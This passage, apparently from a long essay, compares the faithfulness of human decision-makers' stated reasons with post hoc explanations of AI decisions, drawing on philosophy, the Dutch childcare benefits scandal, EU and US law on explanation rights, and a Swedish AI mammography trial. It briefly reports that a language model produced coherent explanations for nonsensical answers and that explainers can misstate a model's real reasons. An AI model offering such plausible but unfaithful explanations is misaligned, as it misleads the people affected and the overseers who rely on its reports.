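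Peters expects reasons to regulate conduct best where social feedback is common, such as in medicine and the courts. Recruitment by letter looks less promising, because revealing an inconsistency requires comparing at least two decisions, and each applicant normally sees only her own.

Inconsistencies are also harder to notice when the features of the cases are correlated. If age and experience nearly always go together, a recruiter who says he goes by experience but actually goes by age will seldom make a decision that conflicts with his stated reason. If only one CV in 50 separates the two, a colleague who checked every decision could catch him at most 2 per cent of the time. This is a particular problem in the recidivism case, where the correlation between age and ethnicity makes the false explanation predict well but also hides the official's inconsistencies from the people who are supposed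 to correct him. Others are therefore least likely to correct a person whose stated reason is false but predicts nearly every case.

The model leaves out self-correction that happens without a critic. Huebner notes that people find many kinds of conformity intrinsically rewarding, and a recruiter who has just written "lack of experience" may well look for experience in the next CV even if nobody will check. But a recruiter who confabulates doesn't know that his stated reason differs from what drove his decision, so he may pay more attention to experience without ever suspecting that he should pay less attention to age.

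The model's assumption that the recruiter corrects himself whenever someone challenges him is also optimistic. He could instead say that the 45-year-old career changer had shown unusual maturity. Huebner reports that Zawidzki himself thinks people sometimes talk about beliefs and desires to excuse conduct that departs from a norm. If the recruiter explains away half of the challenges, the expected gap after ten decisions, with a 30 per cent chance of being noticed, is 0.28 instead of 0.12.

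### What the lack of complaints can show

Peters argues that the reasons people state usually match their real ones, with exceptions such as weakness of will. To live up to a stated reason, a person has to know a good deal about his own dispositions. If people were generally wrong about what moves them, they would often fail to do as they had said, and others would constantly criticise them for it. Such criticism happens but is not pervasive.

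The premise about self-knowledge is plausible, because someone who doesn't realise he is impatient with nervous candidates will find it hard to stop. But the lack of complaints has other possible explanations. People may not see the inconsistencies, as in the 2 per cent case, or they may see them and say nothing. Strijbos and de Bruin observe that nobody expects perfect consistency and that people let each other save face. A junior colleague who has noticed a pattern in the recruiter's rejections also has her own reasons to keep quiet.

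Peters also needs criticism to be common enough to make people act on the reasons they give, and rare enough to show that they already do. He could reply that the prospect of criticism is enough, so a well-disciplined profession would see very little of it. That may be true, but there would be just as little criticism in a profession where nobody checked whether people acted on their reasons. To tell the two apart, someone would have to compare a large number of decisions with the reasons given for them, and Peters offers no such comparison.

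### Consistency after a wrong decision

Even if the recruiter reforms completely, he rejected the first applicant because of her age. Peters says that a commitment cannot change the cause of a past decision. The recruiter's reform benefits later applicants, including the same woman if she gains experience and applies again. For an applicant preparing to reapply, a reason that the recruiter will act on in future may be more useful than an accurate account of why he rejected her.

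His reform could make things worse for someone contesting the decision. Suppose she complains, and the firm examines the fifty decisions he has made since. If he has kept his word, they will all fit the reason he gave her, and the firm may conclude that he had been going by experience all along. His later consistency would then count as evidence against a justified complaint.

People can also conform to a bad reason they have given. Suppose the recruiter had said that the applicant "wouldn't fit in with the team". This may have been only a passing impression, but having said it, he would be under some pressure to reject the next person who seemed different. If he did, his explanations would become more faithful and his decisions easier to predict, but the reason still wouldn't justify those decisions, and applicants would be treated worse.

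Writers on mindshaping acknowledge that it can shape people in harmful ways. McGeer accepts that some of the norms people hold each other to sustain unjust relations between the sexes and between races. Matteo Mameli, who coined the word "mindshaping", was interested in self-fulfilling expectations. In an example that Huebner takes from him, adults expect girls to have certain emotions and keep them away from boys' toys and games, and the girls' different experiences then lead them to behave as the adults expected. In *Politicizing mindshaping*, Peters (2025) argues that political labels can also shape people harmfully, and that the harm may be underestimated because democratic societies tolerate more hostility in these labels than in many others.

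A defender of Peters could reply that a bad reason is easier to attack once someone has said it aloud. McGeer describes calling people to account as partly a negotiation over what the norms should be, so a colleague who hears "wouldn't fit in" can object to the standard itself as well as to its uneven use. But this requires a colleague who rejects the standard, and in an office where everyone shares it, the same pressure for consistency will enforce it.

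### Intuitions that began as reasons

Peters's second argument is about decisions whose reasons the decision-maker can no longer state. An experienced doctor may be sure of a diagnosis without being able to say what convinced her. Psychologists often contrast such fast, effortless judgments (System 1) with slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2). With practice, tasks that once needed System 2 become System 1 tasks. As a student, the doctor learned which signs mattered and why, and she applied the rules consciously while teachers criticised her mistakes. She now recognises the pattern at once and has forgotten the reasons.

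Her judgment is opaque, but it developed from reasons that she and others had once examined. Peters adds that people can deliberately train their automatic reactions. They can expose themselves repeatedly to examples that contradict a stereotype, or make a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". He notes that some of these methods work better than others.

Suppose a diagnostic program reaches the same conclusion and its explainer cannot give a reason either. Peters thinks this opacity is more troubling because the program found its own correlations in a large amount of data, and often nobody had considered whether they were good reasons for a diagnosis.

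He concedes that people absorb prejudice in the same way. A doctor who trained under colleagues who took some patients' pain less seriously could pick up that habit along with the sound ones, and feel equally certain of judgments based on either. To tell which kind of intuition she was relying on, she and her patient would need to know how she acquired it or how her past diagnoses had turned out. People can also check a program's past diagnoses, so the doctor's only advantage is whatever they know about her training.

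The difference in origins is also less sharp than Peters suggests. The hiring model learned from past applications. If these record which applicants recruiters accepted, the model learned from decisions that people made for good and bad reasons, and its outputs may reflect both. His contrast fits better where a program learns from outcomes, such as which patients turned out to have the disease. But those outcomes correct the program during training, and a doctor who never hears what happened to her patients gets no such correction.

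This argument supports trust in the doctor's decision more than trust in her explanation. If a patient asks why she is sure and she has forgotten, she may well put together a reason on the spot. Her training makes her diagnosis more likely to be sound, but it doesn't make that reason a more faithful account of how she reached it.

### One person and one program

Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent and trustworthy than algorithmic ones, and accepts that algorithms may still be more accurate, transparent or trustworthy overall. His claim is enough to refute the view he attributes to Zerilli and colleagues, that human decisions are never more transparent. But the applicant can't use it to decide which of her two rejection letters to believe.

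He goes further and writes that human explanations in fields such as medicine and law "likely often are more transparent" than those of AI systems. Whether this is true depends on how often doctors and judges depart from their stated reasons and how often somebody notices. Apart from the rarity of complaints, his main evidence comes from experiments in which people kept to choices that the experimenters had tricked them into defending. These experiments are evidence about whether people keep to a stated choice, but only indirect evidence about whether a judge will apply the same reason to the next defendant.

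The comparison is also between a single person and a single AI system. Peters sets aside combinations of the two, such as a simple model whose rules people can inspect and revise. At the second firm, for instance, an engineer might compare the rejection letters with the scores, discover that the model relies on age, and retrain it. Peters allows that programmers can correct such errors, but the engineer would be making the correction, not the explainer.

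His argument depends on the explainer having no influence on the system that decides. This is true of a program like LIME, but less clearly true of a language model that rejects one candidate, writes a reason, and then assesses the next candidate in the same conversation. The reason is now part of the model's input, so it could affect the second decision even without any criticism from colleagues or commitment by the model.

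## The view that institutions make reasons accountable

A recruiter is more likely to keep to his stated reasons if colleagues notice when he departs from them, but often only the applicant reads his letters. Courts make such scrutiny more likely. A judge gives her reasons in public, the losing side can challenge them in a higher court, and lawyers in later cases can quote them to her or her colleagues.

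In 2021 the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure used arrangements like these to answer the equal opacity argument. He does not dispute that individual minds are limited, but he objects that the argument compares one mind with one program and leaves out the social and institutional side of human reasoning, a mistake he calls an "atomistic bias". A judge passing sentence, for example, works from statutes that a parliament has debated, hears lawyers look for weak points in each other's cases, and writes for an appeal court that may disagree with her. Even if she misunderstands her own motives, these people can still find fault with her reasons.

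Maclure draws on the political philosopher John Rawls's ideal of public reason, under which those who exercise public power owe citizens reasons that people of different religions and outlooks could accept. Maclure argues from this ideal that organisations should be legally required to show that they can explain and justify automated decisions about people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, had already used the same ideal to ask what principles decision-makers may appeal to when they justify an automated system's output.

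In the argument about mindshaping, the recruiter's reason becomes reliable because he changes his conduct to fit it. On Maclure's account, the recruiter need not change, provided that someone else can examine his decisions and overturn them. Maclure can therefore grant that a person with no institution around him is as opaque as a program. But his argument then suits judges much better than the recruiter at the first firm. It offers that recruiter little support, because he answers to no appeal body and his employer may never look at his letters.

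Professions come somewhere in between. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* gives the example of a solicitor whose clients often follow her advice without asking for everything behind it. The paper still counts the advice as explainable, because she works under professional standards and is prepared to justify it when required. This kind of trust needs no explanation in most cases, but someone must occasionally ask for one.

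*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* points out that knowledge of social norms can help people understand a human decision even when the person who made it cannot give the reason. If every recruiter at a firm rejects CVs with a two-year gap, an outside investigator can discover the custom even if no recruiter mentions it. She could also look for the source of patterns in the hiring model's decisions in the past applications it learned from, but with the recruiters she has the advantage of already knowing what office customs are like.

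### How a reason becomes a rule

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) quotes the legal theorist Frederick Schauer, who observed that a reason is typically a rule or principle "broader than the decision itself". A decision to reject a job applicant concerns one person, but "she has only one year of experience" is a reason for it only if one year of experience counts against anyone who applies for the same post. Schauer concluded that people who give a reason commit themselves, at least provisionally, to deciding later cases by it.

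The commitment is provisional because a later case may differ in some way that matters. Suppose the 45-year-old career changer also has one year of relevant experience, but has managed staff for twenty years. The recruiter can reject the 25-year-old and interview the career changer without contradicting himself, as long as he cites the management experience. This new reason applies beyond the case, so another 25-year-old who has spent three years running her parents' shop can now appeal to it. Each exception the recruiter justifies therefore adds to the rules that others can hold him to.

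In a court, the commitment a judge makes by giving a reason can extend to other judges. A judge who never met the author of an earlier judgment may have to follow its reasoning or explain why the new case is different. A confabulated reason binds her as firmly as a faithful one, so she does not need to know whether the stated reason was what moved her predecessor. Institutions add this wider commitment to individual self-regulation, which makes the accuracy of introspection matter less.

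It also makes giving reasons risky, because nobody can foresee every case a rule will cover. Juries give no reasons. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues suggest that the law restrains jurors' judgment by other means, such as making them deliberate together.

The second firm's automatic letter has the form of a rule, but the hiring model does not apply it as one. Another applicant with one year of experience might pass because of her grades or her age. The 33 points that LIME attributed to experience in the earlier example describe how the model behaves near one applicant and do not constrain its behavior elsewhere. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that such an explanation cannot serve as a rule or as guidance.

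### Four functions of reasons in law

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues ask why the law so often requires reasons, and identify four functions that giving reasons serves. They then ask whether explanations of algorithms, written for the people the algorithms affect, could serve each function.

The first function is to produce a better and more just decision. An official who will have to write down her reasons tends to work more slowly and carefully, and to favour outcomes she can defend. This effect can begin before anyone asks her for a reason. Experiments have tested how far this is true. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues, like Peters, find no equivalent effect in a prediction program, which does not care what colleagues think of it.

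Reasons also support due process, a fair procedure in which people can answer the case against them. An applicant who knows the reasons for a decision can prepare a better argument against it and estimate her chances on appeal, and written reasons give the reviewing body something to review. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think that tools such as LIME and SHAP provide clues for engineers rather than supporting due process. An ordinary person would need an expert to explain a chart of feature importance. They add that a firm in dispute with the applicant may manipulate the explanation.

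The third function is to acknowledge people as agents. Giving someone a reason treats her as a person who can understand and dispute it, even if she has no right of appeal. Giving reasons also matters to the decision-maker, who acts as a rational agent by having reasons for what she does. This benefit to the decision-maker disappears when a program decides. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues leave open whether a program can acknowledge anyone's autonomy.

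Finally, reasons strengthen the decision-maker's authority, because people accept a decision more readily when they know the grounds for it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues find that explanations of algorithms also strengthen authority, and may do so better than human explanations. They cite research in which GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, produced coherent explanations even for nonsensical answers. They regard this success as a danger, because people may trust a system whose explanations do nothing to improve it.

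Even the fourth function carries over to the program only in part. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues attribute a human official's authority partly to her feeling accountable and being bound by her past decisions. Neither applies to the program. An explanation can still make the program's decision acceptable, but a false explanation can do that too.

Their case is weaker on due process. The applicant may not understand a chart, but she would understand a letter, like the one in the car insurance example, stating that the hiring model would have passed her with four more years of experience. She would still have to trust the firm to report this honestly.

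The argument about better decisions is also mainly about the program. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that a duty to explain might influence the people who can change a model, which are its designers and the organisations that use it. They guess that this effect is probably small, but give no measurement of it.

### Who answers for a program

At the second firm, managers bought the hiring model, set the pass mark at 50 and approved the wording of the letter. A court can order the firm to produce its records, question its engineers and award damages against it. The law often treats human decisions similarly. If the recruiter at the first firm discriminates against young applicants, his employer may have to pay. Someone can therefore be held accountable for an algorithm's decisions even if nobody can punish the algorithm. If punishing the firm leads its engineers to retrain the model,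 the punishment may affect the model as criticism affects the recruiter.

A duty to give true reasons could also change which models firms choose. A firm that risks a lawsuit over each false letter has a motive to buy a model whose explanations it can verify. The strength of that motive depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of detection, just as the recruiter's self-correction depends on how often others notice his lapses.

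But the firm may be accountable for a decision it doesn't understand. If the applicant complains about the recruiter, the recruiter's manager can question him, compare his answers with his notes and ask why he interviewed someone else with the same experience. The manager responsible for the hiring model has to ask engineers, who may have to rely on an explainer. The firm may also reject the applicant using a score from another company, without ever having seen how that company calculated it.

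Public bodies face the same difficulty. In *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning*, Cofone argues that courts and agencies must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use AI, though AI can make this harder. Cofone's example is the Dutch tax authority, which for most of the 2010s used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in claims for childcare benefits. Although the algorithm could not be held responsible, the state could, and in December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros, partly because the system had used applicants' nationality as an indicator of risk.

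The same affair counts against Maclure's confidence in institutions, because an appeal corrects a mistake only if the judges recognise it as one. Tax officials made parents repay a whole year's benefit over small faults in their payments or paperwork. People made this policy and gave legal reasons for it, and parents could appeal. Yet the country's highest administrative court upheld the officials' reading of the law until October 2019, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

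### One judgment and its appeal

The English case *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* illustrates how the checks on a human decision work. A couple who had bought a flat relying on a professional valuation sued the valuers for negligence. The dispute depended on whether the building had shown signs of structural movement, and the two sides' experts disagreed. The trial judge found for the valuers because he preferred their experts' evidence, but he did not explain why he preferred it.

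The couple appealed, and in 1999 the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because neither they nor the appeal judges could tell whether the trial judge had a good reason for believing one set of experts over the other. The court did not decide that he had been wrong about the building. It treated the duty to give reasons as part of due process (the second of the four functions) and added that having to write reasons concentrates a judge's mind (the first).

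The ruling led losing parties to appeal on the ground that a judge's reasons were inadequate, and in 2002 the Court of Appeal heard three such appeals together in *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick*. It dismissed all three because it could work out each judge's reasons by reading the judgment alongside the evidence. It also advised parties to ask the trial judge for fuller reasons before appealing.

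That advice saves the cost of an appeal, but it weakens the check. A judge who expands her reasons after learning that the loser wants to appeal has a motive to make them look as sound as possible. Her explanation is literally post hoc, and she may not remember exactly what persuaded her.

Appeal judges can compare a reason with the transcript and the expert reports, and ask whether it supports the result, but they have little means of finding out whether it caused the result. Suppose the judge in the *Flannery* case had believed the valuers' experts because they spoke with more confidence, but had written that he believed them because their measurements were more complete. If the measurements were more complete, the appeal court would probably have upheld his judgment. An appeal therefore mainly tests justification, and tests faithfulness only where a false reason also conflicts with the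 record.

Some writers think the law needs only good justifying reasons, regardless of motive. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* argues that a person's motives are a black box too, so an AI system that produced equally good reasons would satisfy the law as well as a judge does.

This works for a dispute about cracks in a wall but not for a discrimination complaint, which is entirely about what caused the decision. An appeal normally concerns one decision, so it would seldom reveal that the recruiter had rejected a 25-year-old for "lack of experience" but excused the same lack in a 45-year-old.

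Institutions may also accept poor reasons. In *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning?*, Simon (2026) argues that the predominant strand of American judicial reasoning violates the norms of principled legal reasoning. Simon attributes the violations to the mental processes that allow people to make complex decisions at all. Appeal judges presumably have those processes too, so they may share the faults of the judges they review.

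### One credit score under European law

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in court documents as CK, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. Her case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the main European ruling on explanations of automated decisions. The ruling came from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts.

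Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

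The phone operator had issued the refusal, and Dun & Bradstreet had produced the score. The CJEU had ruled on this kind of arrangement in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the court held that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. A scoring company therefore can't avoid the rules by leaving the final refusal to its client.

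CK first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from saying more. It had told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score.

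The ruling was final, but Dun & Bradstreet sent CK no new information. When she asked Vienna's city council to enforce the ruling, the council refused on the ground that the company had already met its obligations. This was a human decision with a stated reason, and CK could test the reason herself because she knew what the company had sent her. She challenged the refusal in the Vienna administrative court.

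CK had no such way of testing the company's explanation. The Vienna court found clear indications that it was false. The information given to CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment had treated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. A court-appointed expert said that CK needed the data about her that the company had used, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation's accuracy.

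The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data. In effect, the law requires the explanation to be faithful, since a plausible account of some other procedure would not satisfy this wording. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling CK how far different personal data would have changed the result could be sufficient. If the real assessment differed from the one the company had described to her, the company had to explain the difference.

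The expert had asked for more than this. The formula and the list of scores would have let CK check the explanation, but a short statement about what would have changed the result is easy to understand and hard for her to verify. The CJEU left part of the checking to the supervisory authority or the court, which must receive any material that a company believes would reveal trade secrets or other people's data and decides how much of it the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that trade secrets come first. According to the CJEU's own summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

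A company that gives a false explanation breaks the GDPR. The supervisory authority can order it to comply and fine it up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The person affected can claim compensation for any damage. But a false explanation does not automatically cancel the decision under the GDPR. The couple in *Flannery* got a new trial because the judge's reasons were inadequate, whereas CK could win a truthful account of her score and still have no phone contract. More than five years passed between the final Austrian ruling and the CJEU's answer.

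The rejected applicant at the second firm could use the same articles if she lived in the EU, because a program scored her CV and sent the letter without human involvement. The GDPR's preamble gives automated recruitment as an example of such a decision. She would have a harder case if a recruiter had looked at her score and then decided for himself. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that they still had to go through the legislative process.

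### The right to explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions in which a person and a program both take part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, including many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and the courts. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person affected must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then require the organisation to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

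Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so its main use will be in cases that fall outside the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions. If the recruiter had read the applicant's score before rejecting her, his firm would have to tell her what part the score played in his decision. He could sincerely say that it made little difference and be wrong, since he would be describing his own reasoning as well as the program's. An explanation given under Article 86 can therefore contain both human and algorithmic errors.

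The date from which applicants can rely on it has become less clear. Most of the AI Act's provisions were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises an amending regulation that appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. According to Leaseurope, an association of European leasing companies, the rules on high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as a hiring model, and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

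Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies, which was originally set for August 2026. But the article depends on the classification of systems as high-risk, which is part of the separate high-risk rules. An applicant could argue that she already has the right, while a firm could answer that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. December 2027 is the safer date to plan for. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, also records a grace period for organisations' duty to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system. Without that notice, people who don't know a program was involved are unlikely to ask what it did.

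Article 86 gives the applicant no right to inspect the model or see other people's scores. If she suspects that the explanation is false, she can complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems, which can demand documents. The Act's list of fines for specific breaches does not include Article 86, so the consequences of a false explanation depend largely on each member state's penalties. Like the GDPR, the article does not reverse the decision itself.

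### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either state the specific principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It cannot simply say that she failed to reach the required score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender must disclose a principal factor even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repaying a loan, but need not explain how or why the factor counted against her.

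These rules require faithfulness but leave the lender some choice about which reasons are "principal". The commentary describes two acceptable methods for a scoring system. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The methods can give different reasons, as in this invented example with a pass mark of 64.

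| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 22 | 26 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 19 | 21 |

The applicant lost most on her credit history when compared with people who just passed (12 points behind), but most on income when compared with everyone (20 points behind). Both statements are true of the scoring system. A lender that named only the leading reason could comply with the law by citing either, although citing credit history would encourage her to wait and citing income would encourage her to look for a better-paid job. SHAP's results similarly depend on the choice of comparison.

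The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender could not excuse a missing or vague reason by saying its model was too complicated to understand. It added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders that use them must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible with some models. In 2023 it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on the Bureau's sample form if it was not the real reason. For instance, a lender that based a decision on where a customer shopped could not just cite her "purchasing history".

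The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone who wants to rely on the circulars should check that it still maintains them. A circular only sets out the agency's reading of the law. The requirement to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the statute, Regulation B and its commentary, so a lender with an unexplainable model would have much the same problem without the circulars.

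An applicant cannot check the notice on her own because she cannot see the model or other people's files. Regulators can examine the lender, and she can sue and ask the court to order the lender to disclose its records. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep the information used in a decision for 25 months after notifying the consumer. If the reason was false, she can claim compensation for her losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

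However, the regulation excuses an "inadvertent error" in a notice, which it defines as a mechanical, electronic or clerical mistake that happened despite procedures reasonably adapted to prevent it. Suppose a lender's explainer cites income when the model relied on the applicant's postcode. The lender might call this an electronic error, but it would have to prove that it had such procedures. That would be hard if it had never compared the explainer's reasons with the model's behaviour.

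## The view that trust should rest on testing or on simple models

A lender that cannot check its explainer could do without one by testing how well the model's decisions turn out and asking customers to trust the record, or by replacing the model with one simple enough to read. Each option has defenders, who think the choice between a person's reasons and an explainer's is the wrong one to argue about.

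### Trust earned by results

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended testing with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they had used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism was still uncertain. Doctors have also made mistakes by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong.

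London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where people understand loads and materials well enough for an explanation to support the claim that a bridge will stand. Because medical knowledge is rarely so complete, he would accept an opaque program that had passed demanding tests. He says developers should validate it on data from several settings and compare it with existing care in a trial that follows patients forward in time. Regulators should then limit it to the task it was tested on. He thinks choosing a less accurate program because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk and needs some other benefit to justify it.

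Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base a similar view on "computational reliabilism". On this theory, a doctor is justified in believing a program's recommended dose of chemotherapy if the program gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability comes from checks against known answers and experimental data, tests of whether a result is an artefact of the model's assumptions, the record of earlier uses, and expert judgment.

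Supporters of this view also argue that post hoc explainers only shift the problem of trust from the program to the explainer. If an explainer reports that a skin cancer program relied on the size, shape and colour of a mole, the doctor needs a reason to trust the explainer, which may be just as opaque as the program. This objection doesn't apply to a model that people can read directly, because it needs no separate explainer.

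Durán and Jongsma do not think an algorithm's reliability settles what a doctor should do. If a program detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, one doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both believe the prediction and put safety first, and each can explain the choice to the parents without explaining the algorithm.

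### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest test of this kind in cancer screening is a Swedish trial of mammograms (breast X-rays). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every image, or to screening with AI support. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), the AI program sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and it highlighted suspicious areas.

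The researchers then counted interval cancers, meaning those that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | With AI support | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

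The main question was whether AI support would lead to more interval cancers. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent, so they could conclude that AI support was not unacceptably worse. The result did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers, although ecancer reported the 12 per cent as a reduction.

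The difference in the share of cancers detected was statistically significant. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so most of the extra 76 would probably not have come to light within two years otherwise. Finding some of them early may have saved lives, while others may never have caused harm. Chance may also account for part of the difference.

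The trial therefore supports trust in radiologists and the program working together. With this program, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, screening found more cancers without raising more false alarms. At least one radiologist read every image, and the radiologists could assess the areas the program had highlighted for themselves, so the trial did not test how well the program would work alone or if it gave radiologists only a score.

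Testing is less informative about one woman's result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim figures for the first 80,033 participants. With AI support, radiologists recalled about 22 women in every 1,000 for further tests and found cancer in about 6, so roughly 28 in 100 recalled women had cancer. A recalled woman can reasonably take this as her starting risk, but it is an average over all recalled women, regardless of what the radiologist or the program saw in each case.

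The average also doesn't show her whether the program reacted to a tumour or to something irrelevant. Rudin cites a network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment and not the patient's condition. If a woman is recalled, further tests will determine whether she has cancer, and her doctor can use the results to explain the diagnosis. A woman who is cleared gets no further tests. About 1 in 650 women in the AI group had an interval cancer, and none of them could learn from the trial why screening had missed it.

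### Decisions whose outcomes nobody sees

In the trial, researchers could identify missed cancers because they also followed the women whom screening had cleared. A firm that rejects applicants rarely learns how they would have done in the job. Suppose a hiring model selects 100 of 1,000 applicants and 80 of them do well. If 90 of the 900 rejected applicants would also have done well, the model found 47 per cent of the good candidates. If 450 would have, it found only 15 per cent, but the firm's records would look the same.

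The firm could instead check whether the model's decisions match its recruiters' past decisions. That comparison is quick, but a model that had learned the recruiters' dislike of young applicants would do well on it.

Sentencing has the same gap, because nobody can observe whether a prisoner would have reoffended if released. When judges do release people, the outcome takes years to emerge, and the records usually show arrests, which depend partly on where the police look. Later events cannot reveal whether a sentence was deserved.

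Even good outcome data may arrive too late. The last woman joined the Swedish trial in December 2022, and the full results appeared in January 2026. If a firm retrained its hiring model every year and its test took that long, it would be using a different model by the time it had the results.

The firm could close some of these gaps by hiring a random sample of applicants who scored below the pass mark and seeing how they performed, but a court could hardly release prisoners at random. London would allow a program to do only what tests have shown it can do, so without such data his own rule counts against these programs.

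Expert judgment, another sign of reliability that Durán and Jongsma accept, only partly fills the gap. Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that under their theory, a program that inferred criminality from photographs of faces would be rejected even if it did well on a technical test, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality. An expert can make that judgment knowing only what goes into the program. To judge a hiring model that combines many legitimate facts about an applicant, she would have to know how it combines them, which requires an explanation.

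### Accurate programs and the people who use them

Buijsman also argues that, even if trust should rest on results, a program's accuracy does not show how good the decisions will be, because in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Without help, they were right 55.5 per cent of the time. With advice from a program that was right 86 per cent of the time, they were right 53.9 per cent of the time, largely because they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of the cases where the program disagreed with them.

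People can also rely on a program too much. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters given a program that was 85 per cent accurate spent less time and effort on the task than those given one that was 75 per cent accurate, and they did worse.

In a study by Spatola, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on it more, and continued to after its accuracy fell. But Buijsman acknowledges that the usual explanations, such as lists of important features, have done little or nothing to improve people's decisions. He replies that these lists did not help people predict what the program would do either, so they cannot have produced much understanding. That may be right, but it means he is arguing for explanations that mostly do not exist yet. The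 exceptions he cites are a few studies in which researchers designed explanations to make a particular answer easy to check.

His other argument is that contesting decisions improves later ones, because it exposes mistakes that the organisation can then correct. An applicant who knows what data the firm used can point out a wrong date on her CV without understanding the model. If the data are right but the model weighed them badly, she needs to know how it weighed them to identify the mistake. Developers also need to know this to prevent the same mistake, although Buijsman admits that retraining is often their only remedy.

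None of this undermines the evidence from a trial like the Swedish one, which measured how well radiologists and the program did together. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results in practice, no one can object to it on the basis of outcomes. He also thinks that people who contest a decision have a claim to the reasons for it, whatever the results.

He would therefore give opaque programs tasks that leave the final decision explainable. At one health insurer, a program approves claims that score highly and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without its help, so anyone whose claim is refused can ask a person why. A firm could likewise use the hiring model to invite applicants to interview but leave every rejection to a recruiter. Rejected applicants could then be given a human's reason, though it would have the same weaknesses as other human explanations.

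### Models that people can read

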